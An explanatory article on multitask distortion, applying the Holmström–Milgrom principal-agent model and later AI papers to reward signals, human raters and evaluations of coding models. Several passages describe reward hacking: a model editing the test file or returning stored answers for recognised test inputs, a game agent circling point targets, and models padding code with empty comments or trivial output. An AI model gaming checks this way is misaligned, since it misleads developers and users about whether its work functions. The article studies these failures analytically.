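# Multitask distortion in AI reward signals and in the work of human graders

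## Reward signals, graders and the problem of several goals

Multitask distortion is the shift of effort from unscored goals to scored ones when both draw on the same limited resource. Economists worked out the idea for employees on performance pay. AI researchers have since borrowed it to describe the effect of training a model on a score that covers only part of what its developers want.

A developer might train a model to write software by running each program against a set of tests and rewarding the model when the program passes. Users want programs that work, but they also want readable code and documentation, because somebody will have to fix and extend those programs later. The tests don't check readability or documentation. Writing documentation adds nothing to the reward and takes up output that could have gone into getting the program to pass. Training will therefore tend to produce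 working programs with thin documentation, even though nobody at the company decided that documentation didn't matter.

Problems of this kind are common. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, cites a count in which 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT programming solutions had faults of style or maintainability. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes coding agents whose changes pass the tests but damage the project's structure. Neither finding shows that training on tests caused these problems, since models also learn from a lot of untidy human code.

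### How a score trains a model

A language model writes by sampling, so the same request can produce a different program each time. Reinforcement learning uses this variety. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, describes the process for its coding model in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It picks a programming problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make better-scoring behaviour more likely. The score used for this adjustment is the *reward signal*.

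Suppose a model in such a loop makes four attempts at a problem, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and two of them pass. The average is 0.5. Each passing attempt scores 0.5 above the average and each failing attempt 0.5 below, so the adjustment favours whatever the passing attempts did. On the next problem all four attempts pass, and one of them includes careful documentation. All four score 1, which equals the average, so the adjustment is zero. Any habit the model has of documenting its code comes from earlier training on code that people wrote, and nothing in the reward helps preserve it.

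The obvious fix is to add more rewards, and developers do. Cursor rewards coding style and communication, penalises the model for leaving its own to-do items unfinished, and adds rewards when odd behaviour appears during training, such as when the model started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. The successor, Composer 2.5, earned reward for brevity and elegance as well as success, according to the article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

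The size of a second reward needs to be chosen carefully, however, because some training methods divide the differences within a group of attempts by their spread. If all four attempts pass and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for documentation, the division gives that bonus as much influence on training as a pass would have in a group where the other three attempts failed. Cursor omits the division for this reason. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than fifty papers and finds that correctness, security, efficiency and readability are hard to reduce to a single number. It recommends test results as the main reward wherever the code can run.

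A *grader* is whatever supplies the score. A paid human *rater* can read two programs and say which is better. Developers often train another model, a *reward model*, to predict such ratings and use its predictions as the reward signal, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An automatic check can run the tests or compare an answer with a known one, which produces a *verifiable reward*. An AI judge, which is another language model, can read the program and score it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders along the same lines. The tests in the example cannot assess documentation, but a rater or an AI judge could, if the instructions and time allow.

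Graders also work outside training. In an *evaluation*, the developer gives the model a task and scores the result, but the score goes to people and does not change the weights. The same test suite can serve for both training and evaluation. Evaluation scores still influence the final system, because people pick the version that scored best and rewrite prompts until the score rises. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." For example, if developers test only whether a model searches the web when it should, it may end up searching for almost everything.

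Evaluations of code also neglect some goals. Cursor complains that they mostly measure whether the code works, while developers also care about readability, speed and cost. Similarly, of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any quality other than the one they set out to improve. The exact count may be somewhat off, because Kadam used a language model to help sort the studies and was the only person to check its decisions. Still, so few studies measured other qualities that a decline in documentation could easily go unnoticed.

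### The model and the rater as agents

Economists call the party who wants work done the *principal* and the party who does it the *agent*. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives the examples of an employee working for a manager, a lawyer serving a client and a doctor treating a patient. The principal cannot see the agent's effort directly, and so pays for a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal wants. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong incentive pay for an easily measured task can draw effort away from other tasks.

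Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this scheme to AI. The developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the reward serves as an inevitably incomplete contract. In their example, a robot is sent to get coffee. Its designer thinks of this as one task, but also wants the robot to avoid harming anybody in the break room. Similarly, the developer in the coding case thinks of writing the program as one task, but wants at least two things done.

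The word "agent" has a weaker meaning here than it may seem to. An employee has wishes before signing a contract, whereas a model's goals, to the extent it has any, come from training that the developer designed. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formalize the argument and assume only that the model behaves *as if* it were dividing a limited budget among different kinds of quality, with the score influencing the division.

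Cursor makes the budget concrete by including in the reward a penalty that grows with the amount of text the model generates and the number of tools it uses, steeply at first and then more gently. With simple settings the penalty is 2√(1 + x) − 2, where x is the amount of work. Three units of documentation then add 2 points of penalty to a job that otherwise took almost no work, and about 0.3 to a job that had already taken 99 units. Under a tests-only reward with a penalty like this, writing documentation would reduce the model's reward, especially on small jobs.

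The rater is also an agent. A developer, or a contractor on the developer's behalf, pays someone to judge programs but cannot see how carefully that person reads. If the pay is per comparison, the rater has good reason to judge by whether the program runs and skim the rest, because running a program takes a minute, while checking the documentation against the code line by line may take half an hour. If the developer then checks raters on their speed, or on how often they agree with one another, those measures are also imperfect proxies for careful work. Pay schemes differ, and whether real raters behave this way is an empirical question.

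When raters compare programs in a hurry and skip the documentation, it has little effect on which program they prefer. A reward model trained on those comparisons will give documentation little weight, and the coding model will get no more credit for it than the tests gave. The developer, meanwhile, may believe that human judgement has taken care of readability. Time pressure can affect the tests too, because the people who write them usually have a deadline.

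### Noise, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Scores can go wrong in other ways, and people often run these together with multitask distortion. The coding model helps to separate them.

The simplest fault in a measure is random error, or noise. Some tests depend on timing or on a network connection, so a correct program can pass on one run and fail on the next. Over enough runs these errors average out and the better program scores higher. Repetition doesn't help with documentation, however, because the tests don't measure it. Holmström gives an example of a measure that has no error but still rewards the wrong thing. The agent has two activities, the measure is their sum, and the principal values only one of them, so a principal who pays for the measure also pays for worthless activity. The coding tests have the opposite fault, since they leave out something valuable, but greater precision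 wouldn't fix that either. Given enough ratings, an erratic rater who reads the documentation may provide a better signal than a test suite with no noise.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Before anyone used the tests to train a model, the pass rate may have been a decent guide to overall code quality, because careful programmers tend to write code that works and to document it. After a model is trained on the pass rate alone, a high pass rate no longer indicates good documentation. In this case, multitask distortion causes the result that Goodhart's law describes.

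The law also covers other mechanisms. If a model writes a hundred programs and only the highest-scoring one is kept, part of that program's lead will come from luck or from some quirk that happens to raise its score. The score will therefore overstate the program's quality, even though no training took place and no effort shifted. Kadam reports what looks like an example. When a ranker that relied on an automatic code analyser picked the best of several attempts, correctness on hidden tests fell as the number of attempts grew for both of the Gemma models in the experiment (open models from Google). Kadam thinks much of the lost correctness in the wider experiment is specific to one benchmark that the models had probably seen in training, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

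Effort can also shift without making the measure less valid. Documentation may get worse while the pass rate remains a sound measure of whether programs work. The mistake is to treat the pass rate as a measure of overall quality.

Reward hacking is getting a high score by means that do not achieve the intended goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. A coding model could do the equivalent by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers, or by editing the test file so that everything passes. The program then doesn't work, so the score is wrong even as a measure of whether the code works. A model that neglects documentation, by contrast, can write working programs and pass the tests without cheating.

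Usage of the term "reward hacking" varies. Wang and Huang define it as exploiting gaps in an evaluation, but they also apply it to what they prove, which is that a model will put too little effort into qualities the evaluation misses. Exploitation and neglect are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. Locking the test file stops the model from editing it but doesn't improve thin documentation. Scoring the documentation may reduce the neglect, but it also gives the model something new to exploit. If an automatic check counts comments, for example, the model can add empty ones. Kadam found examples in the literature of models that produced trivial code after training on a single automatic quality signal, presumably because an analyser finds little to flag in a nearly empty program.

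### Fixed metrics and discretionary judgement

Anyone who scores work with several goals has to decide how much of the scoring to fix in advance. *Metric-based scoring* applies a rule that the principal set beforehand, such as whether the work passes a set of tests. In *discretionary judgement*, a person assesses the work as a whole and is free to weigh whatever seems relevant.

The advantage of a metric is that, flaky tests aside, the same program gets the same result whoever runs the check. But the rule covers only what its author foresaw, so it can overlook missing documentation or reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grader expected 96.124991… and marked down 96.12. The score rose to 95% after the grading and tasks were repaired and the model was given a less restrictive setup. The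 rounding rule accounts for some unknown part of that increase.

A senior engineer who reads the program can object to the missing documentation even though nobody put it on a list. But such reviews can be inconsistent, because another engineer may not mind and the first may let it pass at the end of a long day. Anthropic mentions disagreement among raters and reviewer fatigue as problems with human review.

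The choice between a metric and discretionary judgement is partly separate from the choice between people and machines. A rater who ticks off a fixed checklist is applying a metric, while an AI judge loosely instructed to pick the better program is doing something close to discretionary judgement. Many developers mix the approaches. According to Anthropic, a coding evaluation typically relies on tests for correctness and on an AI judge with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, for overall quality. How the scores are combined also matters. Masud and colleagues describe a training method called Posterior-GRPO that counts a preference score for the model's reasoning only if the program passes its tests, so good reasoning cannot make up for broken code. If a developer scored documentation the same way, a well-documented program that failed its tests would earn nothing for its documentation.

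## The economic model of effort divided between tasks

Most employees earn a fixed wage, even in jobs where the employer could measure part of the work and pay for it. Early economic models of performance pay had trouble explaining this. In those models the employee had a single task, so the only reason to limit bonuses was that results depend partly on luck and the employee dislikes risk. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave the employee several tasks. In their model a fixed wage can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

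### How the agent chooses

In a simple example, a human programmer divides her effort between working code, t₁, and documentation, t₂, which together form the vector t. Her effort has a private cost to her, C(t), which covers tiredness and whatever else she could have done with the time, and a benefit to the firm, B(t), both measured in money. The firm can't observe t. It sees a signal for each task, equal to her effort on that task plus random error, and some signals may be too noisy to use. It pays her a fixed salary plus a rate a for each unit of signal.

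Holmström and Milgrom had shown in an earlier paper that paying a constant rate per unit is the best contract when the agent works continuously, watches her results accumulate and can adjust as she goes, given a particular form of risk aversion. Holmström explains the intuition with a salesperson who earns a bonus for hitting a monthly target. If she is far short near the end of the month, or has already hit the target, she will try to push sales into the next month. With a constant commission, one more sale is always worth the same to her. The model fits commissions and piece rates over a month or a year better than it fits a whole career.

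The programmer maximises her expected pay minus her cost of effort. She therefore increases her effort on each task until one more unit would cost her as much as it pays, which gives a₁ = C₁ and a₂ = C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of the two kinds of effort. If the firm has no measure of documentation, a₂ is zero, and she documents until any more would be a burden. She may still write some documentation, because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so marginal cost starts out negative.

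The best contract maximises the joint surplus, which is B(t) − C(t) minus a charge for risk. The firm cares about her cost because she can work elsewhere, so her salary has to make up for effort and risk. With one paid measure, the risk charge is ½·r·s²·a², where r is her aversion to risk and s² is the variance of the noise. The salary only divides the surplus between them. If the firm could dictate her efforts, it would set each one where its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, an outcome economists call the *first best*.

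### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Suppose the firm can measure code but has no measure of documentation. As long as she does some of both, the best rate for code is

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the firm of one more unit of code and one more unit of documentation. An extra unit of code raises the marginal cost of documentation by C₁₂, and an extra unit of documentation raises it by C₂₂. When she writes one more unit of code, she has to cut documentation by C₁₂/C₂₂ units to bring its marginal cost back to zero. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra code minus the value of the documentation she drops.

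The denominator lowers the rate because of risk, and it equals 1 if the measure has no noise or she doesn't mind risk. The term C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is how much the rate must rise to get one more unit of code, once she has readjusted her documentation. If she barely responds to money, each extra unit of code requires a large increase in the rate, which exposes her to a lot of risk for little gain.

The best rate for code depends on the sign of C₁₂. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes. An afternoon of coding leaves her with less time and patience for documentation, so the firm should pay less for code than code is worth. If it is negative, the tasks are complements. Perhaps writing the code helps her understand the program, which makes it easier to document. Rewarding code then produces more documentation as well, and the best rate goes up. The formula accounts for this interaction in the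 agent's costs, but has no corresponding term for whether users get more out of having code and documentation together.

As a numerical example, let B = t₁ + t₂, so that a unit of either task is worth 1 to the firm. Let C = (t₁² + t₂²)/2 + 0.5·t₁·t₂ − (t₁ + t₂), and assume there is no noise. The programmer's two conditions are then t₁ + 0.5·t₂ − 1 = a and t₂ + 0.5·t₁ − 1 = 0, which give t₁ = (2 + 4a)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2a)/3.

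| Bonus per unit of code | Code | Documentation | Benefit | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | −0.50 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| First best | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 0.00 | 2.67 |

A negative cost means that on balance she enjoys that amount of work. Here C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is 0.5, so the formula gives a rate of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which matches the table. A bonus of 1 pays her the full value of the code, but she then does no documentation, and the surplus is the same as with no bonus. The total benefit is still higher than with a bonus of 0.5, so a manager who looked only at output would probably prefer the bigger bonus. The surplus is lower because putting all her effort into one task is more tiring, and the firm has to compensate her for that. Even the best bonus closes only a quarter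 of the gap in surplus between the fixed wage and the first best.

The best rate changes considerably with these numbers. If noise and risk aversion together make r·s² equal to 1, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. If documentation is worth 2 per unit instead of 1, the best rate is exactly zero, and if it is worth more than that, the formula gives a negative rate, which is a fine for writing code. Holmström and Milgrom point out that an agent who can freely spoil her measured results would do so to avoid the fine. The firm then does best to pay nothing for code, even though code is valuable and the firm measures it perfectly. If the tasks are instead complements of the same strength (C₁₂ = −0.5) and documentation is again worth 1, the best rate is 1.5, more than the code itself is worth.

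### When a fixed wage is best

Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1 gives conditions under which no bonus is worthwhile. Suppose a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, here grouped together as "care". The proposition rests on three assumptions. First, the burden of the work on the contractor depends only on his total hours, not on how he divides them between timeliness and care. Second, a job done without care is worth nothing, even if it finishes on time. Third, the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without extra reward.

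Under a fixed wage, the contractor works the hours he is content to work and has no reason to prefer one activity to the other, so he divides his time however the homeowner asks. The homeowner asks for the best division, and the job has positive value. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor moves every hour to punctuality, because it takes the same effort as care and pays more. The job becomes worthless, and he also works longer than he would like. A fine for punctuality doesn't help either, because it makes him drop punctuality altogether, which the homeowner could have requested under the fixed wage without exposing him to any risk. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

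The result is much more abrupt than in the programmer example, where a bonus of 0.5 only halved the documentation. Suppose T is the contractor's total hours and his cost is T²/2 − T, so that he is content to work one unit without a bonus. Suppose also that the benefit is twice the square root of the product of care and punctuality, which is zero if either is missing. A fixed wage yields a surplus of 1.5. A bonus of 0.01 for punctuality lowers it to about 0.5, all of which is his own enjoyment of the work. If the benefit were instead the sum of care and punctuality, a bonus of 1 would raise the surplus from 1.5 to 2, which is the first best. Care would still vanish, but the homeowner wouldn't particularly need it. Perfect substitution alone therefore doesn't justify a fixed wage.

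The assumption that people do some work willingly is just as important. A contractor who disliked every hour would do nothing for a fixed wage. In models with a single task, economists can usually assume that nobody works without incentive pay, because this doesn't affect the answer. With several tasks, it can. If the programmer's cost doesn't include the term −(t₁ + t₂), she enjoys none of her work and writes no documentation, whatever the bonus is. The firm then has no unpaid effort to protect, and the best rate for code rises from 0.5 to its full value of 1.

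If such an agent's unmeasured task is essential, the firm needs some measure of it, even a poor one. When effort is perfectly substitutable between the tasks, Holmström writes, the firm should pay both at the same rate so that the agent will accept any division of effort, and should keep that rate low because the measurement is noisy.

As evidence, Holmström and Milgrom observe that home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. They put this down to commercial buyers being better able to specify and monitor quality. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline clause useless. Such observations are consistent with the model but do not test it. Later field experiments with factory workers and teachers tested it more directly.

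### Congruity between the measure and the value

A measure can cover both tasks and still give them the wrong weights. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, one for its distortion and one for its risk. Congruity, the opposite of distortion, can be represented with simple geometry.

The vector v lists the value to the firm of one unit of each kind of effort, and the vector m lists the effect of each unit on the performance measure. Baker proposed the cosine of the angle between them as an index of congruity. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) shows that the square of this cosine is the share of the first-best surplus that the best bonus can achieve. The result assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, so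 noise in the measure doesn't affect this share, and that the cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts. With this cost function, effort on one task doesn't change the cost of effort on another, and the agent does nothing without a bonus.

Suppose a unit of code and a unit of documentation are each worth 1, so v = (1, 1), and the measure counts only code, so m = (1, 0). The angle between v and m is 45 degrees, and its squared cosine is one half. With the best bonus, which is 1, the programmer puts one unit of effort into code and none into documentation, and the surplus is 1 − ½ = ½. In the first best she puts one unit into each, and the surplus is 2 − 1 = 1. The best bonus therefore achieves half the first-best surplus, which matches the squared cosine.

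The angle is also 45 degrees in Holmström's example of pay for worthless activity, where v = (1, 0) and m = (1, 1). The best bonus there is ½, half of the effort goes to the worthless activity, and the firm again gets half of the first-best surplus. Much less surplus is lost when the weights are only somewhat wrong. A measure that gives code twice the weight of documentation, when the two are equally valuable, still achieves 90% of the first-best surplus.

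In these calculations, the agent would write no documentation even under a fixed wage, so the bonus diverts no effort from it, and a weaker bonus would only mean less code. In Holmström and Milgrom's formula, the bonus does divert effort from documentation. An observer who saw only well-tested, undocumented code could not tell which had happened, and so could not tell whether a weaker bonus would help or do harm.

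Baker's original 1992 model, restated in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993), has one task and many days. The worker's effort is equally valuable every day, but it moves the measure much more on some days than on others, and she knows in advance which days are which. A bonus based on the measure makes her work too hard on the days when effort moves it a lot and too little on the days when effort hardly moves it. Suppose a unit of effort adds 0.5 to the measure on half of the days and 1.5 on the other half. The measure is right on average, yet the best bonus rate is only 80% of the full value of the work and achieves 80% of the first-best surplus. Each kind of day amounts to a separate task, so the squared cosine between the value of effort, (1, 1), and its effect on the measure, (0.5, 1.5), is also 0.8.

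Adding measures can help if they cover what the existing ones miss. In Budde's model, a firm that could pay for code and documentation separately could reach the first best, because it would have a measure of each.

### Weaker incentives, separate jobs and restrictions

The theory's most direct remedy is to pay less for the measured task. Holmström explains why at least a small reduction is worthwhile when the tasks are substitutes. If the bonus equals the full value of code, the last unit of code is worth only the effort it takes to produce, so losing it does no harm, and the documentation that replaces it is worth more than the effort it takes.

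A firm can also divide the tasks between jobs. Holmström and Milgrom consider two identical workers and many small tasks, with effort again perfectly substitutable. They find that each task should belong to one person. One worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should get the rest, with weak incentives and a lighter workload. For example, one programmer could earn a bonus for code while a colleague documented it for a fixed wage, so the bonus would not draw effort away from documentation.

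Giving each worker a single task can raise or lower the surplus, depending on how tiring it is to combine tasks. Two contractors like the one above, each dividing his time between care and punctuality for a fixed wage, produce a surplus of 3.00. If one handles punctuality with the best bonus (about 0.75) and the other handles care for a fixed wage, they produce 3.36. Two programmers who each do both tasks with a bonus of 0.5 produce 4.33 together, while specialists produce at most 3.50, because in that example a mixture of work is less tiring than a single task.

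Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to divide up work. A worker on piece rates can always trade care for speed on the same item, and the employer can't assign the two to different people. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, disputes the rule that each task should have one owner. In his model, having several agents share a poorly measured task can be best when the multitask problem is severe or risk is not very important.

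Another remedy is to restrict the activities that compete with the job. Suppose an hour of work is worth 1 to the firm and the employee earns a commission of 0.2 for it. She will spend time on private business until another hour of it is worth only 0.2 to her, so that hour wastes 0.8. With a commission of 0.9, the waste would be only 0.1. Restrictions are therefore most useful where incentives are weak, and the model predicts that employees whose work is hard to measure will face more rules. The activities to ban are those that would take up too much time, which aren't always the least valuable ones. Bans are also easier to enforce than limits, such as holding personal phone calls to 2% of the working day.

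Holmström and Milgrom cite studies by Anderson and Schmittlein of sales forces in the electronics industry. Companies there were more likely to use their own employees instead of independent representatives when individual sales were hard to measure. According to Holmström, the employees earned fixed wages and could not sell other manufacturers' products, while the independents lived on commission and could sell whatever they liked. The model predicts this combination. This arrangement for employees doesn't solve the programmer's problem, though, because her coding competes with documentation, which the firm also wants.

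### Subjective bonuses and trust

A manager can often see that documentation is good without being able to prove it, so the firm could promise a bonus at the manager's discretion. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, combined piece rates with such a bonus. Baker and colleagues report that in a typical year half of a worker's pay there was based on management's assessment of qualities such as cooperation, innovation and dependability.

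No court can check the assessment, so once the programmer has done the work, the firm can save money by claiming that it was poor. In Baker and colleagues' model, the firm stays honest to protect its reputation, because if it cheats once, the worker never again trusts a promise of this kind. The firm will pay a bonus b only if b is no larger than V/r, where V is the yearly profit it would lose by cheating and r now stands for the firm's discount rate. In their illustration, a firm with a discount rate of 5% can credibly promise the full first-best bonus. At 7% it can credibly promise only 89% of that amount, and at 10% workers wouldn't believe any promise.

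Formal measures can strengthen or weaken this trust. The published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), reports that a sufficiently good formal contract can make every discretionary bonus impossible, including one that would have achieved the first best. A firm has little to lose by breaking its promise of a bonus if it can fall back on a decent formula afterward. With a discount rate of 8% and the settings of one illustration in the 1993 version, a formal measure that alone can achieve only about 52% of the first-best surplus, before deducting what the worker could earn elsewhere, is enough to make discretionary bonuses impossible.

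The opposite happens when the formal measure is too distorted to support a profitable job by itself. A small formal bonus then makes the relationship more valuable to the firm, but the firm still couldn't profit from the formal bonus alone if it broke its promises. It can therefore credibly promise a larger discretionary bonus too. The manager could also adjust the reward for measured performance afterwards, for example by paying less for a good figure that came too easily. That requires the same trust, because a firm could always claim that the figure had come easily.

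Most of this analysis assumes that the manager's assessment is accurate. The main results still hold when the assessment contains errors, but Baker and colleagues leave the study of biased supervisors to later work. A manager who favours friends, or who never opens the documentation, would give the programmer little reason to write it, even if the firm reliably paid its bonuses.

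## Applying the model to trained AI systems

### The reward as an incomplete contract

If an employment contract could specify what the employee should do in every situation and what she would earn for it, her interests would match her employer's exactly. People can rarely write such a contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that developers can rarely write such a reward, for much the same reasons. Neither lawyers nor reward designers can anticipate everything, and careful drafting and engineering are both expensive. A contract can't depend on facts that no court could verify, just as a reward can't include goals that no known technique can teach. The parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate, and a developer may likewise start with a rough reward and plan to revise it.

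Their advice on several tasks follows Holmström and Milgrom. A developer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is much harder to reward consideration for other drivers. The developer may then have to weaken the reward for a quick arrival so that an unreliable reward for considerate driving still has some effect. Sometimes the developer should omit an easily measured outcome from the reward.

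They also suggest a broader reward, by analogy with selling a firm to the person who runs it. An owner gains from anything that makes the firm more valuable, including things that nobody could write into a contract. A developer could reward a system that tags photographs on a social network partly for the network's size, advertising revenue and press coverage. This reward would reflect some harms that a measure of tagging accuracy misses. However, one photo tag barely changes any of these figures, so a system would probably need an enormous amount of data to learn much from them.

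Human contracts also rely on laws and customs to cover what they leave out. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. A language model is somewhere in between. It learns a good deal from human text about what people expect of one another, but further training may strengthen or weaken its tendency to act on this.

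*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's account "mostly a conceptual framework". Other researchers have since tried to express the idea mathematically.

### When a partial reward becomes very costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who values L attributes of the world but can include only J of them in the reward, where J is smaller than L. A robot changes the world step by step to increase the reward. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Apart from the reward and this constraint, nothing connects the robot's behaviour to what the person wants.

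Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. The optimisation could then go as follows.

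| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete reward works well at first but causes problems as optimisation continues. The last step has the worst trade-off, gaining 0.14 on the scored attributes and losing 2 on the others.

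Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process converges, every unscored attribute ends up at its minimum. This may not matter much if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no limit.

The first condition is that sufficiently extreme trade-offs must always turn out badly. Suppose code quality x and documentation quality y share a resource, so that x + y can be at most 2, and the reward counts only x. If the user's utility is x + y, it stays at 2 however much of the resource moves from documentation to code. If it is −(e^−x + e^−y), each additional unit of either quality adds less utility than the one before, and each unit taken away lowers utility by more. Utility is then −0.74 at x = y = 1, −1.14 at x = 2 and y = 0, and about −148 at x = 7 and y = −5. Only the second utility function meets the condition. Formally, for any given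 level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level must be *compact*, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction.

The second condition is that some unscored attribute can fall far enough. Documentation may not meet this condition, because only misleading documentation is worse than none. Safety and community well-being can fall much further. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect disaster from thin documentation, and more reason to worry about systems that influence attributes like these.

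The remedies they prove also depend on strong assumptions:

- **Leave the rest alone.** If the robot can keep every unscored attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. The difficulty is that the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.
- **Revise the reward.** The person can update the reward at regular intervals or switch the robot off. If the robot might destroy diversity for no benefit at all, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. If it gives up an unscored attribute only to gain on a scored one, the person can make progress by always rewarding the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough.
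- **Do both.** If the robot leaves unscored attributes alone and the person keeps rewarding the attributes that currently matter most and least, the process converges to the best possible outcome.

In the example above, additional resources initially add seven times as much value when used for revenue or engagement as when used for diversity or well-being, so rewarding revenue and engagement is correct at the start. At the best point, additional resources add the same value in all four uses, and the designer should stop there. Developers who watch a training run and add rewards when something goes wrong, as Cursor does, follow a rough version of the second remedy, but they can do so only if they notice what is getting worse.

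In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider it unclear whether scenarios like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's are easy to avoid. They prove a related result for an AI system that knows its environment and pursues a fixed goal about outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as stopping at the second row of the table would.

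### Effective weights and the distortion index

Wang and Huang stay closer to the economists' model in their March 2026 preprint. They begin with four axioms that they hope every alignment researcher would accept: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite. Their main result needs a further assumption about exactly how the agent responds.

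Let wᵢ be the value to the developer of quality on dimension i, and let rᵢ be the weight of that dimension in the reward. The agent behaves as if it cared about each dimension according to an *effective weight*:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

The agent has partly absorbed the developer's values, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the influence of the reward relative to those values. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions to maximise the weighted sum of their qualities, with diminishing returns on each dimension. The *distortion index* of a dimension, Dᵢ, is its effective weight divided by its true value, wᵢ. The index is 1 − λ for every unscored dimension and higher for every scored one.

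Under Proposition 1, unscored dimensions get no more effort than they would in the first best, and usually less. The agent's division of effort therefore differs from the first best, and the developer loses value as a result. The proof relies on unscored dimensions having the lowest effective weights relative to their value. If one of them got more effort than in the first best, all other dimensions would too, and the total would exceed the budget.

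The proposition doesn't give the size of the loss. Suppose code and documentation are equally valuable, only code is scored, with a weight of 1, the budget is 1, and quality is the square root of effort. The agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the effective weights. With λ = 0.5 the weights are 1 and 0.5, so 80% of the effort goes to code and 20% to documentation. The total value is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split, a loss of only 5%. With λ = 0.9 the split is 99 to 1, and the loss is 23%. The quality of the documentation falls a lot in both cases, but because of diminishing returns, the first bit of effort on it adds the most value, and at λ = 0.5 the agent still makes that effort.

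Wang and Huang claim that, if effort is equally productive on every dimension, an index above 1 means too much effort and an index below 1 means too little. The claim about an index below 1 is wrong. If the reward weight on code is 0.9 instead of 1 and λ is 0.5, the index for code is 0.95, but code gets 78% of the effort when it should get half. With a fixed budget, whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

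Wang and Huang hope that developers can compute the index before releasing a system, because developers can inspect a reward model in a way that no employer can inspect a manager's judgement. Developers would calculate rᵢ from how the reward responds to small changes in quality, and estimate wᵢ by asking experts or users. Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation, but this seems to measure the wrong thing for a trained model. Training changes the model's weights, so a model that learned to neglect documentation would probably neglect it whether or not anyone was scoring the work. The comparison would then show no difference, which would suggest a λ of zero even though the reward had caused the neglect.

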